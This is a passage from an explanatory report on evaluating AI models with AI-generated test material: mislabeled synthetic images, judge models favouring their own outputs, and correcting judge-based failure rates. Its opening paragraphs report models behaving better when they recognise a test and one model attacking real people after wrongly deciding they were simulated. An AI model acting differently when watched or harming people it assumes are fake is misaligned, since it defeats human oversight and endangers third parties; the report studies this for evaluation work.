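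*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness had been making it behave better. Suppressing these features may have had other effects too.

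Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap in OpenAI's models. On long tasks in which agents run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles, all six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and correct and wrong descriptions moved them in opposite directions. This may help to explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark. An image model's chat component might likewise be affected less by recognising a test than by guessing whether the test concerns gore or artistic skill.

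Models can also behave much worse when they believe a situation is artificial. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its victims were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

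Evaluators can avoid many of the clues by using material from real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have the new model continue past conversations with identifying details removed. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that with this method, models show awareness of being tested at close to the rate seen in ordinary traffic. A company with an image generator could similarly replay its users' requests, but it would then test only what people already ask for and miss the unfamiliar combinations that an agent can supply.

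## Do generated test images show what their labels say?

In the violence example, the target draws pictures. When the target reads pictures instead, the agent has to supply them. It can write a prompt, give it to an image generator and use the same prompt as the picture's label. This saves work because nobody has to look at the picture, but the generator may have left out, added or changed something. If so, a target that describes the picture correctly is marked wrong.

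Suppose a company wants to test a filter that blocks gory uploads. Its AI agent asks an image generator for an open wound, but the generator, which has its own safety training, draws a bandaged arm. The image is still labeled "unsafe", so when the filter correctly lets it through, the evaluation records a miss. Items like this lower the filter's measured sensitivity even if it makes no mistakes.

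### What generators get wrong

In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) gave four production image generators the 48 most demanding of about 7,000 descriptions of real photos. One model wrote weighted criteria for each picture and another applied them, so no person graded the results. Average scores ranged from 63 to 85 out of 100. The two highest-scoring generators lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. The other two more often garbled text, and one of them, Ideogram 3.0, also tended to leave out things the prompt asked for.

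One description was of a car-shaped mailbox with "1118 PRINTERY RD." on its sign. All four generators wrote the address correctly, but FLUX.2 and Ideogram drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels. An agent could still use FLUX.2's picture to test whether a model can read the address, but the label would be wrong if the question was what the mailbox is shaped like and the expected answer was "a car". The agent therefore has to check the detail that its question is about.

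Mismatches become more common as prompts get harder. *FineGRAIN* (2025) reports that generators could draw a single object fairly consistently but did much worse as the number of objects rose. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent generators score about 0.90 on GenEval, which has simple prompts. *EPIC* showed that GenEval's automatic scorer rejects many correct pictures, so the true figure may be higher. Hu and colleagues also wrote 801 very hard prompts with AI help, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks they could score.

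The hardest test images are therefore the most likely to have wrong labels. An agent that searches for the target's failures will tend to collect mislabeled images, just as it collects a verifier's mistakes.

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that require reasoning, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, presumably because the language model solved the problem first. On spatial tasks, it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. When a different model rewrote the prompts, the overall share barely changed from what it was without rewriting.

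An agent can also draw with code. GPT-6 Astra wrote web pages to display the requested scenes, and 40.5% of them met every requirement. The pages were less attractive than the image models' pictures, and a target's answers about dice drawn with code may be weak evidence of how it interprets photos.

### How many labels are wrong

For *Gen-n-Val* (2025), Huang, Fang and colleagues generated pictures of single objects to train models that find and outline objects. Their standard prompt asked for one object, such as a single orange, and gave a short definition of it. About 44% of the resulting pictures were invalid, many because they showed several objects. The team then had an agent write more detailed prompts that specified features such as colour, lighting and viewpoint. At first, 37% of the agent's prompts were invalid, for example because they mentioned extra objects, so the team used an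 automatic procedure to improve the agent's instructions. With the improved prompts, about 7% of the pictures were invalid.

In the paper's abstract, the 7% is the result of the whole pipeline, but in the main text it is the rate before the last step, in which a second agent discards bad pictures. The team hand-checked 300 pictures that the second agent had accepted and found 17 (5.7%) bad, mostly because traces of background remained around the object. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so this sample doesn't show that the last step lowered the rate below 7%. The two figures may also cover different faults.

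Of 300 pictures the second agent had rejected, 96 (32%) were usable. For example, it rejected a picture of a cracked egg because its instructions required an intact object. The team deliberately made the filter strict, since keeping a bad picture in training data usually does more harm than losing a usable one. In a test, such losses can cause agent-legible drift. If the filter removes every picture of a cracked egg, the test no longer measures whether the target can recognise one.

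In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave objects invented names and studied whether vision-language models would keep using the names as the objects changed. Gemini image models drew 90 objects and altered them in up to 20 steps, for instance by removing one part after another. A judge model checked each step, requested up to ten new attempts if the change had failed, and later reviewed the whole sequence.

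The authors then checked 100 pairs of neighbouring pictures and found 18 faulty. Either the requested change was missing or something else had changed too, such as when the generator removed one part but added another elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. The generator works from its own previous picture, so an unwanted change can carry over into every later step. If 18% of steps were faulty and the faults were independent, 86% of ten-step sequences would contain at least one faulty step.

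Faults like these may be spread unevenly. Tür and colleagues found familiar objects the hardest to alter, perhaps because the generator tends to preserve familiar forms. By the last step, people's agreement that the altered object could share the original's name was two points lower, on a seven-point scale, for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. Weaker alterations to the familiar objects might explain part of this difference. However, the vision-language models rated both groups about equally, which counts against this explanation.

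### A correct picture can still be unlike a photograph

A generated picture of a teapot can have the right label and still be easier to recognise than most photos of teapots. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier on pictures from each of 13 open image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They used 200 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

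A classifier trained on real photos correctly identified 73.0% of other real photos. A classifier trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, correctly identified 45.5% of real photos, and one trained on pictures from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, identified 9.9%. Accuracy was generally lower with newer generators, though the decline wasn't steady. When classifiers were trained on real photos and tested on synthetic pictures, they were more accurate on pictures from newer generators.

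Both trends make sense if newer generators draw more typical examples. Given only a category name, they often put the object in the centre, clearly visible, against a plain or blurred background. A classifier trained on cluttered photos works well on such pictures, but one trained only on such pictures fails on clutter. The photo-trained classifier's success is some evidence that the labels are right, since it could hardly identify these pictures if many of them showed the wrong object.

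A test built from such pictures will probably overstate how well a target recognises things in photos, however many pictures it uses. If most targets score close to 100%, the test will also fail to separate good targets from mediocre ones. The size of the effect for today's vision-language models is unknown, because the study used smaller classifiers and only open generators.

More detailed prompts remove part of the problem. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues generated images from detailed captions of real photos instead of category names, the images captured more of the variety in real photos, and classifiers trained on them did better on real photos. The images' fine texture barely improved, however. An evaluator can estimate the remaining bias by also running the target on a few hundred real photos of the same subjects.

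### Matching synthetic pictures to real ones

Differences between real and synthetic pictures cause more trouble when a test contains both. Suppose the target has to detect AI-generated images. If the real half is photos from the web and the synthetic half comes from prompts that people sent to image generators, the two halves will show different subjects. A detector could score well by calling every dragon synthetic and every car park real. *REALIS* calls this difference in subjects the content gap.

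Every prompt in REALIS describes a real image, so a photo of a car park has synthetic counterparts that also show a car park, and a detector can infer very little from the subject alone. The REALIS team also applied the same limits on size, brightness and complexity to the real and synthetic images, because removing more of one kind than the other creates a new clue. Each real image stays in the same part of the dataset as its counterparts, so a detector can't be trained on one and tested on another.

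Matching only works if the generator follows the prompt. The team left out some older generators because they followed the detailed prompts poorly, which would have brought the content gap back. A model also scored every synthetic picture for quality and relevance to its prompt, and the team discarded those with low scores. The team kept only 22% of the original 13 million real images, removing, among other things, very cluttered scenes and pictures full of text, so the real half isn't typical of the web.

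An existing detector called RINE rated a random synthetic image as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one 97% of the time on GenImage, an older benchmark. On REALIS's validation images, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. REALIS also has newer generators, so the content gap may not explain the whole drop. After training on REALIS, RINE reached 96% on the test images. The synthetic images evidently still differ from the real ones in some consistent way, and the team warns that matching the content doesn't remove low-level traces of the generator.

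Pairs of photos and their synthetic counterparts could be useful in other tests. If the model being tested answers the same questions about both images in each pair, the difference in accuracy indicates how much easier or harder the synthetic images are. Someone still has to check the labels, because a photo of three dogs may have a counterpart that shows four.

### How well models spot faulty pictures

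An agent can ask a vision-language model to check the pictures, but Hu and colleagues found that a model often answers wrongly when asked directly whether a picture contains, say, eight blue caps. So they had the model mark each cap with a box and check the boxes, and a program then counted them. For simple questions, such as whether there are many dice in the picture, the model agreed with people 94.7% of the time without these steps. If the marking failed repeatedly, for example because objects were tiny or overlapped, they dropped the task from that generator's score, which avoids unreliable verdicts but can also cause drift.

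A model's verdicts can conflict with each other. In Abdoli and colleagues' mailbox example, the judge marked the address on the sign in FLUX.2's picture as exact, then deducted points for garbled or illegible characters in the same address.

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, tested whether models notice badly drawn people, with faults such as deformed hands or extra limbs. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and sensitivity (also called recall):

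F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low. The agent in the violence example, with a precision of 91% and a sensitivity of 80%, has an F1 of 0.85. Averaged over five sets of images, the results for two models were:

| Model | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
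| Gemini 2.5 Pro with ArtifactLens | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o with ArtifactLens | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

On their own, both models were usually right when they reported a fault, but they missed most faults. ArtifactLens is a scaffold, software that organises calls to a model without retraining it. It checks for each kind of fault separately, zooms in on each person and shows the model ten similar pictures with their correct labels. It also searches for better instructions. Instructions written by language models tended to advise flagging a fault only if confident, but advice to flag faults even when unsure worked better.

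Reaching an F1 of 0.82 took up to 5,000 labelled pictures for each set. With 400 for training and 200 for choosing the best setup, F1 was 0.74, so a few hundred labels gave most of the improvement.

An F1 of 0.82 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the pictures were faulty. The paper lists fault rates of 65% to 71% for the five sets, and at those rates a detector that flagged every picture would have an F1 of about 0.81. Gemini's average precision and sensitivity with ArtifactLens imply that it also flagged roughly 60% of the sound pictures. (Elsewhere the paper gives the range of fault rates as 50% to 70%. At 50%, it would have flagged about 30% of the sound ones.)

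If an agent used this detector on 10,000 pictures of people, 700 of them faulty, it would remove about 630 of the faulty pictures but also, at the 60% false-positive rate, about 5,600 sound ones. The agent could easily generate replacements, but unusual poses and partly hidden hands would probably become rarer in the set.

People didn't agree closely with the labels either. Burgess and colleagues had ten people look for faulty hands in 600 pictures, and their majority verdict had an F1 of 0.70 against the existing labels. People disagreed most about small or blurred hands, crowded scenes and artistic styles. So some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably matters of judgement.

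Misshapen objects were harder to detect than misshapen people. Gemini's F1 on objects was about 0.40, and adding example pictures and improved instructions did not improve this. Newer models may do better, but evaluators using one to check pictures of objects should first measure its error rates on a calibration set of such pictures.

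## Does a test favour the model that wrote it?

A wrong label usually counts against every target that reads the picture correctly. But some errors help one target more than the others, which can change which target comes first. Self-bias is the advantage a model gets on tests that it wrote or judges. It matters most when a company uses its own model to compare its products with its rivals' products.

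A model that writes test inputs may write ones it handles well, partly because of the same habits that make its prompts different from those people write. A model that judges outputs may prefer those that resemble its own. If one model does both jobs, it can benefit from both effects.

In the violence example, a self-biased judge would make different errors on different models. Suppose two image models, one from the judge's own company and one from a rival, each draw a violent picture for 8% of prompts. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe pictures from either model. It catches 80% of the rival's violent pictures, but only 70% of those from its own company's model. The rival then scores 11.0% and the company's model 10.2%, although they are equally safe.

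A model that scores highest on a test it wrote may be the best model, so evidence of self-bias has to come from comparing its results on that test with its results on other tests.

### Separating the writer from the judge

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, mainly for machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that models know less well (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three then translated every text into English.

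The team isolated the effect of writing the test by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic quality measure unrelated to the three models. They isolated the effect of judging by having each model grade translations of texts that people had written. In a third version, each model both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

For each text, the team ranked the three translations, with 1 as the best, and then averaged the ranks. A model's self-bias is

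its average rank on its own test − the mean of its average ranks on the other models' tests.

A negative number means that the model does better on its own test. When Claude wrote and judged, for example, its average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. Its self-bias was therefore 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. The averages over the four languages were:

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
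|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first. Claude came first on its own test and last on the other two.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound, because all three models had significantly more self-bias when they wrote the texts and did the judging than when they only wrote the texts. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced more self-bias than doing both. The judging experiment used different texts, so the paper doesn't treat the two results as directly comparable. The results are good evidence that judging adds to the advantage a model gets from writing the test, but not that writing the test adds to the advantage it gets from judging.

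The measure also relies on rankings from rival models, which aren't neutral. If Gemini and GPT-4.1 both rank themselves too high, Claude falls in their rankings, which makes Claude's ranking of itself look more biased. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a more reliable standard.

### Why a model does better on its own texts

In the main experiment, each model wrote an English translation along with each text, which may have led it to choose texts it could translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translations, its MetricX score rose from 2.7 to 8.5 (lower is better). Self-bias still persisted without the translations, at −0.52 for Gemini, −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and −0.76 for Claude on Bemba.

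The models also wrote repetitively in languages they handled poorly, each in its own way. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's contained long runs of repeated phrases. One of Gemini's texts about mobile phones repeated a single Aymara word dozens of times. Gemini left out the repetition when it translated that text.

This advantage was weak overall. Among Gemini's repetitive Aymara texts, its translations removed the repetition in only about two more cases than its rivals' translations did. Claude wrote no such texts and still had the strongest self-bias when it did both jobs, so severe repetition can't fully explain self-bias.

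Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues suggest writing four times as many texts as needed and keeping the quarter that least resemble the model's other texts. With MetricX as the judge, self-bias shrank from −0.24 in the most repetitive quarter to −0.17 in the least repetitive for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to 0.05 for Claude. The paper calls Claude's improvement the most modest, but it is the largest by the paper's own figures. The remedy did less when the models also judged. Claude's self-bias then shrank only from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

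The team also tried open-ended questions modelled on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Each model wrote questions and graded the answers from 1 to 6. In Bemba, self-bias was −0.39 for Gemini, −0.22 for GPT-4.1 and −0.18 for Claude. In English and Korean, it was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both, almost the same as in Bemba. The paper describes self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, which doesn't fit the GPT-4.1 results. Writing a test in a widely used language therefore doesn't reliably prevent self-bias.

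Self-bias matters less when a strong model tests weaker ones. In Bemba, all three models ranked the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order.

### Studies that found little self-bias

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026) examined whether the model that writes a programming test affects the results. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 code-completion tasks from the same instructions. After checks, 1,800 tasks remained, about 600 from each model. A program runs the tested model's code against hidden tests, so no model decides whether the code works.

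Six of the nine targets were newer models from the generators' companies. Kumarappan and colleagues estimated the advantage a target got from being in the same family as the generator, allowing for differences in the targets' ability and in the tasks. The advantage was small and not statistically significant. The targets' rankings were also similar across the three sets of tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91. The team concludes that there is no evidence of systematic favouritism, but doesn't rule out every effect of the generator.

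A modest advantage could still exist. Even with a correlation of 0.92, one of the nine models could move up two places while two other pairs of neighbours swapped. The top two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were only 0.2 points apart. For a single target that passes about 40% of tasks, the standard error of the difference between its pass rates on its own family's 600 tasks and on the other 1,200 could be as much as 2.4 percentage points. Combining the targets makes the estimate more precise, but the paper doesn't give the size of the advantage. No generator was also a target, so the study measured whether tasks favour models from the generator's family, which may be a weaker effect than a model's advantage on its own tasks.

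Shin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ROLECONFLICTBENCH*, did test the generators themselves. GPT-4.1 wrote almost 14,000 stories in which someone has to choose between two roles, such as father and judge. The target picks the role that should come first. Its score measures how far its choices depart from what the urgency of each situation would suggest, so lower is better. The team then remade the dataset with one other generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

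| Target | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1 | 66.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did 5.8 points better on its own stories than on the other generator's, while the scores of the other three models tested differed by about a point or less. Its lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 points to 7.2. This looks like self-bias, although the comparison has no margins of error and only two generators. Shin and colleagues see a "clear absence" of self-preference because Gemini did best on both datasets and the order of the models didn't change. But Gemini was already first, so a bigger lead couldn't change the ranking.

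*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well image models combine several reference pictures, for example by giving one person another's hairstyle. Gemini 3 Pro writes yes-or-no questions for each task and answers them for each result. Two of the tested models, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, come from Google, as Gemini does, so the team also had GPT-5.4 answer the same questions about the same pictures.

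GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 ranked first, second and third with either Gemini or GPT-5.4 as the judge. The next three models changed places, but they were within 1.3 points of each other under either judge. Seedream 5.0, for example, was fourth with Gemini and sixth with GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 gave every model a lower score than Gemini did. The two Google models lost 3.4 points on average and the two OpenAI models lost 2.4. Self-bias would produce a difference in this direction, but the two Seedream models, which come from neither company, lost 3.2 points. The judges may have differed in how strictly they treated certain faults. Even if the one-point gap between the Google and OpenAI models is self-bias, the comparison can't show whether Gemini favoured Google's models or GPT-5.4 favoured OpenAI's.

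Changing the judge couldn't show whether the questions themselves favoured Google's models, because Gemini's questions stayed the same. Nano Banana Pro made some of the benchmark's synthetic reference pictures, which might also favour it. For 100 tasks, Zheng and colleagues replaced real reference pictures with versions that Nano Banana Pro had generated from captions. Its score rose by 0.4 points and Seedream 5.0's by 0.2. Nano Banana Pro therefore got almost no extra help from working with its own pictures, though a test of 100 tasks could easily miss an advantage of a point or two.

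### What could reconcile the results

Part of the difference comes from how the studies mark answers. Marking answers by running code removes the judge's self-bias, since the result doesn't depend on whether the style is familiar, but it doesn't remove the generator's. GPT-4.1 still had an advantage on its own texts when MetricX scored the translations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on its own stories even though the scoring used fixed labels.

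Generators also had different amounts of freedom. Xu and colleagues specified only a topic, style and length, in languages the model wrote poorly. The DevBench instructions set out each task's structure, its difficulty and what to avoid. Judges can have more or less freedom too. Zheng and colleagues found that four judge models agreed with each other much more on yes-or-no questions than on numerical scores.

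Filtering probably helped as well. Of the 2,052 tasks written for DevBench, automatic checks removed 130 and human reviewers removed another 122, often because the code was too simple or too much like a textbook. Such reviewers would presumably have rejected a text that repeats one word dozens of times.

Self-bias is easiest to detect, and most likely to change the ranking, when the targets are close in ability but their outputs still differ visibly in quality. When Xu and colleagues tested translation from Chinese into English, each model again gave its own translations the highest average grade, but by only 0.001 to 0.05 points on the six-point scale. Almost all the translations were excellent, which left little room for favouritism.

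### Safeguards and their limits

For *SOMA*, Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) restricted what the question-writing model could write, then removed questions that models could answer by guessing. SOMA tests how well models understand body movement in videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote most of the questions from existing written descriptions of the videos. It selected a relevant stretch of a video, then wrote one correct answer and three wrong ones. It followed detailed instructions for each type of question. In questions about how two hands work together, for example, the wrong answers swap the hands' roles. People wrote the questions about counting repetitions because the descriptions didn't give reliable counts.

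Four models from different families then tried to answer each question without seeing the video, and the team removed any question that at least two answered correctly. This eliminated 45.9% of the 3,928 questions Gemini wrote. A person checked each remaining question against its video and could correct or delete it. The final set has 1,632 questions.

Removing questions that models can answer without the video may also reduce self-bias, since a generator might identify correct answers by its own usual wording. But the filter is crude and probably removed many good questions, because at least two of four models guessing independently at random would be right on 26% of four-option questions.

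The filter may also have put the generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a disadvantage. It was one of the four models used for filtering, so the remaining questions are disproportionately ones it gets wrong when it guesses. It scored 34.8% on the finished test, the lowest of the seven closed models. The low score doesn't rule out self-bias, because the filter could have cancelled out an advantage, and most of the other closed models are newer.

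A more general safeguard is to use one family of models to write the test and another to judge the answers, preferably with neither among the models being tested. Kumarappan and colleagues did this for the part of DevBench that grades how relevant and helpful the code is. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they tested no Google models. It gave its highest grades to Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which passed 32% and 36% of the hidden tests, and a much lower grade to GPT-5.5, which passed 43.5%. Some disagreement is expected because helpfulness isn't the same as working code, but a judge from an unrelated family can still rank models very differently from a test that runs their code.

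Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. Kumarappan and colleagues note that the training data of modern coding models overlaps substantially. Suppose a generator and a judge each misread 10% of pictures. They would both misread the same picture only 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but could do so up to 10% of the time if they had learned the same misconceptions from the same data. Their agreement would then make the wrong labels look reliable.

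SOMA gives a clear example of an error shared across models. On questions about which hand someone used, the 37 models averaged 78.8% correct when the answer was the right hand but only 44.3% when it was the left. The five people who took the test scored 89.8% for the right hand and 92.7% for the left. Tashkovska and colleagues suggest that the models learned to expect right-handed actions because these are more common in their training data. A second judge from another model family would probably miss many of the same left-handed actions.

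## How do sorting errors add up, and can the score be corrected?

Even a judge with low error rates can make a rare failure look several times as common as it is. Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the score. But they have to estimate those error rates from a limited number of human labels, and for rare failures the resulting uncertainty can be larger than the true rate.

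### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose the company in the violence example tests a safer image model with a better judge. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 (1%) are unsafe. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 90 of the unsafe pictures and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. The company reports that 288 pictures (2.88%) were flagged, but only 31% of those are unsafe.

The usual 95% confidence interval accounts only for random error. It runs from about 2.6% to 3.2%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. With 100,000 pictures, it would narrow to between 2.8% and 3.0%.

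The size and direction of the bias depend on the true rate:

| True unsafe rate | Judge's score | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 90% |
| 40% | 37.2% | 97% |

Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is correct only when the true rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. For this judge, that is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 16.7%. The score is too high when the true rate is below 16.7% and too low when it is above. Most safety evaluations of released models involve true rates far below 16.7%.

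Real improvements also look smaller than they are. If the next version of the image model halves the true rate to 0.5%, the score falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%, a drop of about 15%.

The judge's overall rate of agreement with people won't reveal the problem. This judge agrees with people on 97.9% of the pictures, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99%. Hu and colleagues report that their judge matched the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated images. That is a good result, but nobody could correct a failure rate with that percentage alone, because the correction requires separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

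### Faults from several stages

Errors can come from the prompts and images as well as the judge's verdicts. Suppose 90% of an agent's prompts are sound, 85% of the images match their prompts and 95% of the verdicts are right. If the errors are independent, about 73% of the items (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95) are sound at every stage. The other 27% have at least one fault, even though each stage is at least 85% accurate.

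Errors are rarely independent. A crowded night scene is harder to describe clearly, draw and judge, so errors from different steps tend to fall on the same item. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 85% of the items would be sound, compared with 70% if they didn't overlap. But overlap also makes the faulty items harder to find, because a checker that struggles with the same scenes as the generator will pass many of its mistakes.

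Hu and colleagues' results suggest that judges can share many of their errors. Three vision-language models answered the same 365 questions, and every pair agreed more than 96% of the time. If each model were wrong about 4.7% of the time and their errors were independent, two models would agree on only about 91% of the questions. At that error rate, agreement above 96% implies that more than half of each model's mistakes are shared with any other model. Hu and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that their method is robust. It does suggest that the choice among these three models matters little, but a majority vote among them would probably remove few of their errors.

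Some faults leave the score unchanged. A picture with an extra dog can still have the right violence label, and two errors can cancel out. But faulty items distort the results far more in a search for failures, because many of them are counted as failures of the target.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 items are faulty and all of those register as failures, while the target truly fails on 2% of the other 9,500. The agent reports 500 false failures and 190 real ones, so about 72% of its reported failures are faulty items. The better the target, the worse this gets:

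| Target's failure rate on sound items | Reported failures | Share that are faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,400 | 21% |
| 2% | 690 | 72% |
| 0.5% | 548 | 91% |

*EPIC* rechecked GenEval's automatic scorer and found that most of the scorer's reported failures were false. In the colour category, GPT-5.5 passed 29 of the 41 pictures that the scorer had failed.

An agent that works in rounds can make the problem worse by writing variations on earlier failures. Suppose it writes ten variations on each of the 690 failures. If 80% of the variations on a faulty item are also faulty, while a real failure recurs in 40% of its variations, the second round yields 4,000 false failures and 760 real ones, raising the faulty share to 84%.

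### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5

In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI compared two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, with the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, on one fixed set of adversarial prompts:

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Flare | Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
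| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

None of the differences in the last row is statistically significant, either overall or in any single category, although the row appears to show steady progress. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which suits comparisons of two models on the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the models had different outcomes, and computes how likely a fair coin would be to split those prompts at least as unevenly as the models did.

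In the violence and gore category, Sunburst's rate of unsafe images was 0.64% and the older model's was 1.93%. The smallest test set that fits the card's rounded percentages has 467 prompts, with three unsafe images for Sunburst and nine for the older model. If those twelve images came from different prompts, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Sunburst may well be safer, but this test is too small to establish that. The overall rise in safe images was significant for both new models.

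A significance test accounts only for random error, not for the labelling errors that OpenAI warns of. The card doesn't give the judge's error rates. For Sunburst, about 78% of the prompts led to an image that would have reached the user, and the judge labelled 1.4% of those images unsafe. A judge with a specificity of 98.6% would label 1.4% unsafe even if all of them were safe. With a specificity of 99.9%, false alarms would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

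The published rate could also plausibly be too low. An unsafe image counts as shown only if OpenAI's safety monitor misses it and the judge catches it. Suppose the monitor misses 200 unsafe images. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% would find 180 of them if its errors were unrelated to the monitor's. If the judge tended to miss the same images as the monitor, it might find only 80, and the published rate would be less than half the true one.

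The 2.5 figures describe an older system. Images 2.6 came out on November 4 and has a separate card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If nearly all of those are safe, a judge with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 80 million a week.

### Working back to the true rate

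Let *t* be the true unsafe rate, *p* the share of pictures that the judge flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flags come from unsafe pictures that the judge catches and safe pictures that it flags by mistake:

*p* = *t* · *Se* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *Sp*).

Collecting the terms with *t* gives *p* = *t*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), and therefore

*t* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

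In the running example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88 = 1%. The numerator subtracts the 2% of pictures that the judge would flag if all of them were safe. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is the judge's chance of flagging an unsafe picture (90%) minus its chance of flagging a safe one (2%). *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to whether a picture is unsafe. No correction is possible when *J* is 0.

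Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges and work out its confidence interval.

The correction can change a result a lot. In the first version of the violence example, the agent flagged 8% of 10,000 pictures, and it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on the calibration set. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75, or 4%, half of what the company reported.

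### What the correction costs

The company never knows the judge's specificity exactly. Suppose it estimates specificity from 200 safe pictures that people have labelled. On average, a judge with a true specificity of 98% will flag four of them, but the count varies by chance, and the corrected rate varies with it:

| False flags among 200 safe pictures | Estimated specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
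| 2 | 99% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 97% | −0.1% |

The count is two or fewer, or six or more, about 45% of the time. Because the rate is below zero, the company would report it as zero and might conclude that its model never draws anything violent.

More formally, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² · *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² · *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

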